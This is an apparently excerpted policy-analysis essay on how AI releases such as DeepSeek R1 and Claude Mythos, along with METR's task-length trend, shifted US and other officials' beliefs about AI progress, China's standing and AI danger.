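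The voter explanation is much stronger for November. On 3 November, Republicans lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate (CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026)), and with them control of both chambers. In the interview broadcast five days later, Trump said he was open to working with Democrats on AI safeguards. Mythos was seven months old by then, while the election had just given him a new reason to compromise, because he would need Democratic support to pass any AI law in the new Congress. The defeat doesn't show that AI lost his party votes, since the economy, immigration and a war with Iran were also issues.

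## Why some events moved beliefs about pace and others did not

Claude Mythos and the 2026 midterm elections each came shortly before a change in Trump administration policy or rhetoric, and their timing helps to separate their effects. But good timing can be a coincidence. Four things together would show that a result changed an official's view of AI:

- The official stated a view before the result.
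- The official later stated a different view.
- The official, or a record from the time, gives the result as the reason.
- No other cause explains the change better.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, met the first three conditions in early 2026. In January the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five hours. Cotra predicted that this task length would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The fourth condition is less certain, because METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and some of the apparent jump may have been noise.

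No official is known to have said that GPT-4, o3, R1 or Mythos moved their forecast from one specific date to another. Von der Leyen gave an old date and a new one without naming a result that prompted the change. Bengio said o3 surprised him, but he gave no dates.

### Two tests for a cause

Political scientists use process tracing to decide what caused a particular event. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes two tests that suit this problem.

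A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if an explanation is true. For example, o3 can't have changed a minister's mind if the minister had never heard of it, even indirectly. Showing that the minister had heard of o3 keeps the explanation possible but doesn't prove it, because many people heard of o3 without changing their minds.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain unless the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is that o3 made a minister expect faster AI progress, a memo in which the minister moves a forecast earlier and cites o3 would almost prove it. Not finding such a memo is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because ministers rarely write them.

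Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and later researchers have used Bayes' rule to treat them as matters of degree. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that o3 changed the minister's mind. With some invented but plausible probabilities, the two kinds of evidence would have these effects:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if o3 changed the minister's mind | Chance if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
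|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister had heard of o3 | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| A memo cites o3 as the reason for a new forecast | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

A claim that one of the four main releases changed beliefs about pace requires at least a relevant statement or action, after the release, by someone who knew about it. The evidence is decisive if it shows what that person believed before and after the release, and that they gave the release as their reason for changing their view.

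| Release and belief | Evidence that must be present | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pace | Found: British officials wrote that abilities had appeared "faster than we expected" | Missing: they gave no earlier forecast and did not credit GPT-4 alone |
| o3, pace | Found for Bengio and California's advisers, but not for ministers | Nearly complete for Bengio, missing for officials |
| R1, pace | Found for California's advisers, but not for politicians | Missing |
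| R1, standing | Found: Schumer and Sacks said China was catching up | Partial: Sacks said American companies had not realised how close their rivals were |
| Mythos, pace | Doubtful: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already shortened its estimate | Missing |
| Mythos, danger | Found: senior officials met finance leaders within three days | Partial: they acted because of Mythos, but gave no earlier estimate of the danger |

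The evidence is strongest for R1's effect on beliefs about standing and Mythos's effect on beliefs about danger. Several factors could explain this pattern, and more than one may be right. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations do not always exclude each other.

### A Chinese model and a Soviet satellite

R1 scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and contest programming, and o3 did better than both. Yet American politicians had much more to say about R1, and the obvious difference is that DeepSeek is Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations introduced a podcast by saying that DeepSeek had challenged the conventional wisdom that the United States leads the AI race (CFR). The China Daily called it "a historic moment" for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT, according to Adam Segal in Froman's collection of expert reactions.

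DeepSeek's nationality cannot fully explain the reaction to R1, though. The same Chinese company had released V3 and published its cost figure in December 2024, but the best-known American reactions came a month later. Specialists also interpreted R1 differently from politicians. California's advisers cited it alongside o1 and o3 as evidence of how quickly AI was improving, without mentioning China. Nationality probably affected what politicians concluded about R1 more than whether they noticed it.

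Sputnik had a similar effect. In 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union both announced plans to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Sputnik went up in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed less than four months later. Anyone who had believed the announcements had little reason to think that space technology was advancing faster than expected. The surprise was that the Soviet Union came first, which many Americans took as a verdict on their schools, science and armed forces. They also had reason to fear Sputnik itself, since a rocket that could launch a satellite could carry a warhead to the United States.

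When people called R1 a "Sputnik moment", they usually meant something similar. Froman described it as a wake-up call that should create doubt about American competitiveness and lead to new investment. Neither the doubt nor the investment requires believing that AI will improve faster.

Political scientists would call both Sputnik and R1 focusing events. John Kingdon popularized the term in the 1980s for crises and other sudden events that draw attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later defined it more narrowly, as a sudden, rare event that does or could do harm and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. R1 fits Birkland's definition because investors lost money, and Mythos fits because it threatened banks. GPT-4 and o3 fit less well because neither did any obvious harm when it was announced.

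This research explains what gets attention better than what changes beliefs. A flood can put flood defences on a town council's agenda even if its members always knew the river was dangerous. R1 could have made officials talk about China even if they learned nothing new from it. Michael Kuiken of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for example, had already told colleagues to plan on being surprised by China.

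### Numbers and demonstrations

Officials may also respond to results they can understand without help. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam needed little explanation, while o3's 75.7% on puzzles made of coloured grids meant little to anyone who did not know that GPT-4o had scored 5%. R1 was associated with an even simpler figure, the reported $5.6 million cost of the final training run for its base model.

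GPT-4's exam scores were the easiest results to understand, yet Congress's researchers gave them only half a sentence. A result's effect on beliefs about pace seems to depend more on what it measures than on how simple it is. An exam score measures a model's ability at one point in time, so it is evidence of pace only when an earlier score and the dates of both are given. Politicians used R1's price as evidence about cost.

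Direct experience might be more persuasive than any number. Bengio told senators that conversations with systems like ChatGPT had surprised him, and Senator Blumenthal's cloned voice made a strong impression at the first hearing. Anyone could try R1 in a free chatbot app. The public could not use o3 until four months after OpenAI announced it, which may be one reason politicians said so little about it.

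Mythos is a strong counterexample, because the government responded within days although few officials could use the model. A demonstration can also fail to impress, as OpenAI's Deep Research did with Oren Cass. Trying a model once is poor evidence of pace, because it shows what the model can do now but not how quickly it gained those abilities.

### Who vouched for the result

Officials often can't judge an AI result themselves, so they may rely on people they trust. In an experiment by Vivalt, Coville and KC, policymakers gave more weight to a local expert's recommendation than to the entire measured effect of most programmes. Blumenthal attributed the short time horizon he found striking to expert witnesses. The European Commission defended von der Leyen's forecast by naming three company executives and Bengio. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon took its concerns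 to Bessent.

However, expert support was neither sufficient nor necessary for politicians to respond to a model. Bengio vouched for o3's importance in the *International AI Safety Report*, but the British and French ministers who wrote the foreword did not mention the model. Trump and Senator Cornyn both responded to R1 even though they doubted DeepSeek's claims.

Expert support probably matters more for beliefs about pace than for beliefs about standing. A politician can see without help that a company is Chinese and that its chatbot competes with American ones. To judge whether o3's score means that AI is speeding up, they need to know what earlier models scored, how much computing power o3 used and what researchers had expected. That would explain why o3 impressed specialists while R1 impressed politicians. It also fits Mythos, since a banker or minister can understand the danger of a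 hacking tool without knowing whether it arrived earlier than expected. But four releases are too few to test this idea properly, and they differed in many other ways.

### The fall in share prices

The market fall of 27 January 2025 explains the timing of the American reaction better than anything else. R1 had been out for a week when investors began selling, and Trump gave his "wake-up call" speech that evening. In Fortune the next morning, Nolan (2025) described the speech as a response to the $1 trillion loss. If R1's scores alone had alarmed American leaders, more of them would probably have spoken out in the first week, although they were also busy with the start of a new presidency.

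R1 led to the fall in share prices, which led to the politicians' reactions, so the fall is not an alternative to R1 as a cause. But it may have changed what politicians took from R1. Froman explained that investors feared American AI companies were overvalued, because a start-up using mostly less advanced chips seemed able to match them. This fear was about cost and how easily others could build comparable AI. A French company using the same method and chips could have caused much the same fear, but American politicians would have been unlikely to compare it to Sputnik.

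The fall in share prices also does not explain why the concern lasted. Prices partly recovered within the week, but the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated DeepSeek for months and was still warning about China's progress in April. The fall seems to have determined when and how strongly politicians reacted, but it had less influence on what they continued to believe.

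### What DeepSeek was useful for

Kingdon also observed that advocates often have a solution ready before anyone notices the problem, and wait for an event to attach it to. After Sputnik, people who had wanted federal money for education for years presented it as a defence measure, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958.

AI companies did something similar with DeepSeek. In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its plan for AI, and three companies drew three different lessons from the same Chinese developer, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes:

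| Company | What it asked for | How it used DeepSeek or China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A declaration that AI companies may train on copyrighted works | Without it, "the race for AI is effectively over", since Chinese developers would use the data anyway |
| Meta | No export controls on open models | Such models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" |
| Anthropic | Government capacity to test new models quickly | R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons |

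Platformer notes that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for these policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek, which means R1 can't have been their original reason. Anthropic's argument depended more on R1 because it was based on the company's own tests of the model, but Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek did not yet have abilities that directly threatened national security.

People on both sides of the debate over chip export controls also found support in R1. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the two sides "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, and concluded that the controls still mattered. The hypers thought DeepSeek had got around the controls through smuggling or clever engineering, and concluded that they had failed. Because both camps could use R1 to support their position, their public statements are poor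 evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

People may also make claims about pace because the claims are useful to them. Von der Leyen's forecast supported her case for a flexible budget, and an AI company gains investors by promising rapid progress. But in 2025, rivalry with China was a more convenient subject for a president who wanted to keep regulation light. The rivalry was a reason to build faster, whereas a belief that AI was improving faster than expected could have been a reason for more testing.

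Mythos is the best evidence that usefulness alone does not explain which events moved beliefs. The administration had renamed its AI safety institute, mocked worries about safety and quarrelled with Anthropic. It had little to gain from treating an Anthropic model as a serious danger, yet within weeks it asked the company to limit access and considered reviewing new models. Because these steps went against its earlier position, they are better evidence of a changed belief than steps consistent with that position would have been.

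### New officials on the day of R1's release

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, so comparing the White House before and after R1 also means comparing Biden's staff with Trump's. Jake Sullivan had called the speed of change in AI "breathtaking", while Trump and Sacks spoke mostly about winning. R1 may have had nothing to do with that difference. Trump had already promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order on AI.

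One way around this problem is to look at people who kept their jobs. Chuck Schumer led the Senate Democrats before and after R1. In 2024, he joined others in calling for an assessment of how likely AGI was. After R1, he said he was surprised by DeepSeek's achievement and warned that China might reach AGI first. This is fairly good evidence that R1 changed his view of China's position. But the Democrats lost their Senate majority the month R1 was released, so he also had a new reason to stress dangers that the governing party would have to handle.

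The change of administration makes it harder to judge R1's effect on beliefs, but this is much less of a problem for Mythos. Trump, Bessent and Lutnick had been in office for more than a year when Anthropic announced Mythos. Sacks had left his White House post in March, which may have made a change of policy easier, but most of the senior officials were the same. The evidence that Mythos changed their beliefs about danger is therefore stronger than the evidence that R1 changed the White House's beliefs about China, even though R1 got more attention from politicians.

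### Ben Buchanan's lines on a graph

Some officials expected rapid progress because of a trend rather than any one release. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, explained his reasons to the journalist Ezra Klein six weeks after leaving office, in the interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025). Klein pressed him on why the administration had done so little to control such an important technology if it expected it within a few years. Buchanan answered that officials could, without contradiction, "draw the lines on the graph", conclude that the technology would arrive soon, and still lack a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He said the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office.

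Buchanan had a reason to describe the past this way, since a technology due after Biden's term would be the next president's problem. But the administration's actions partly support his account. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* traces the administration's policy to scaling laws, the regular relationship between computing power and a model's performance, and to a small White House team that acted early on export controls. The United States announced its major controls on advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT and all four releases compared here, so none of them can have caused that decision. The controls were aimed at China, so they also reflected a belief about standing, but they would have made less sense to officials who didn't expect more computing power to produce much better AI.

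An official who follows a trend will judge a new model by how far it departs from that trend. If the official expects the best score on a test to rise from 40 to 50 this year, a score of 50 may astonish the public, but the official learns almost nothing from it. A score of 70 would be a reason to expect faster progress. R1's training cost was roughly in line with the trends that British officials had reported in 2023, so it gave officials who followed those trends little reason to change their view of pace. Mythos exceeded AISI's revised trend for hacking, but by then AISI already expected rapid progress.

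### METR's measurements of task length

METR's measurements now form one of the best-known trends of this kind, and the White House economists cited them in January 2026. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

| When METR published the result | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
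| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. At the old rate, the time horizon would have grown from 50 minutes in March 2025 to about six hours by November 2026, but the best models reached more than four times that.

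The comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR had warned in May, when it added an early version of Mythos, that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks. The change also makes Cotra's forecast harder to judge. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January and abandoned in March, but it might have been higher on the old tasks.

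Independent checks support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large would shift a milestone's date by only about four months.

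Equal multiples on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have looked more impressive than it was.

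Officials could also read too much into the word "hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't simply do an employee's daily work. The tasks used to measure horizons are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and can be marked automatically, while most jobs are messier.

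METR's newer tests include some of that messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

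### How a release can change a trend

A new kind of model can make a trend steeper, so trends and individual releases are not always competing explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizons. On three of them, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

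The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could have missed one, because it had only about a year of results on that benchmark from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. Developers also made several changes to their models at about the same time, so the acceleration may have had more than one cause.

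Confirming that a trend has sped up takes data from many later models, and Epoch AI published its analysis 19 months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. By then, an official could cite the faster trend without mentioning the models that started it. Someone who relies on METR's latest doubling time may expect faster progress largely because of o1 and its successors without having heard of them.
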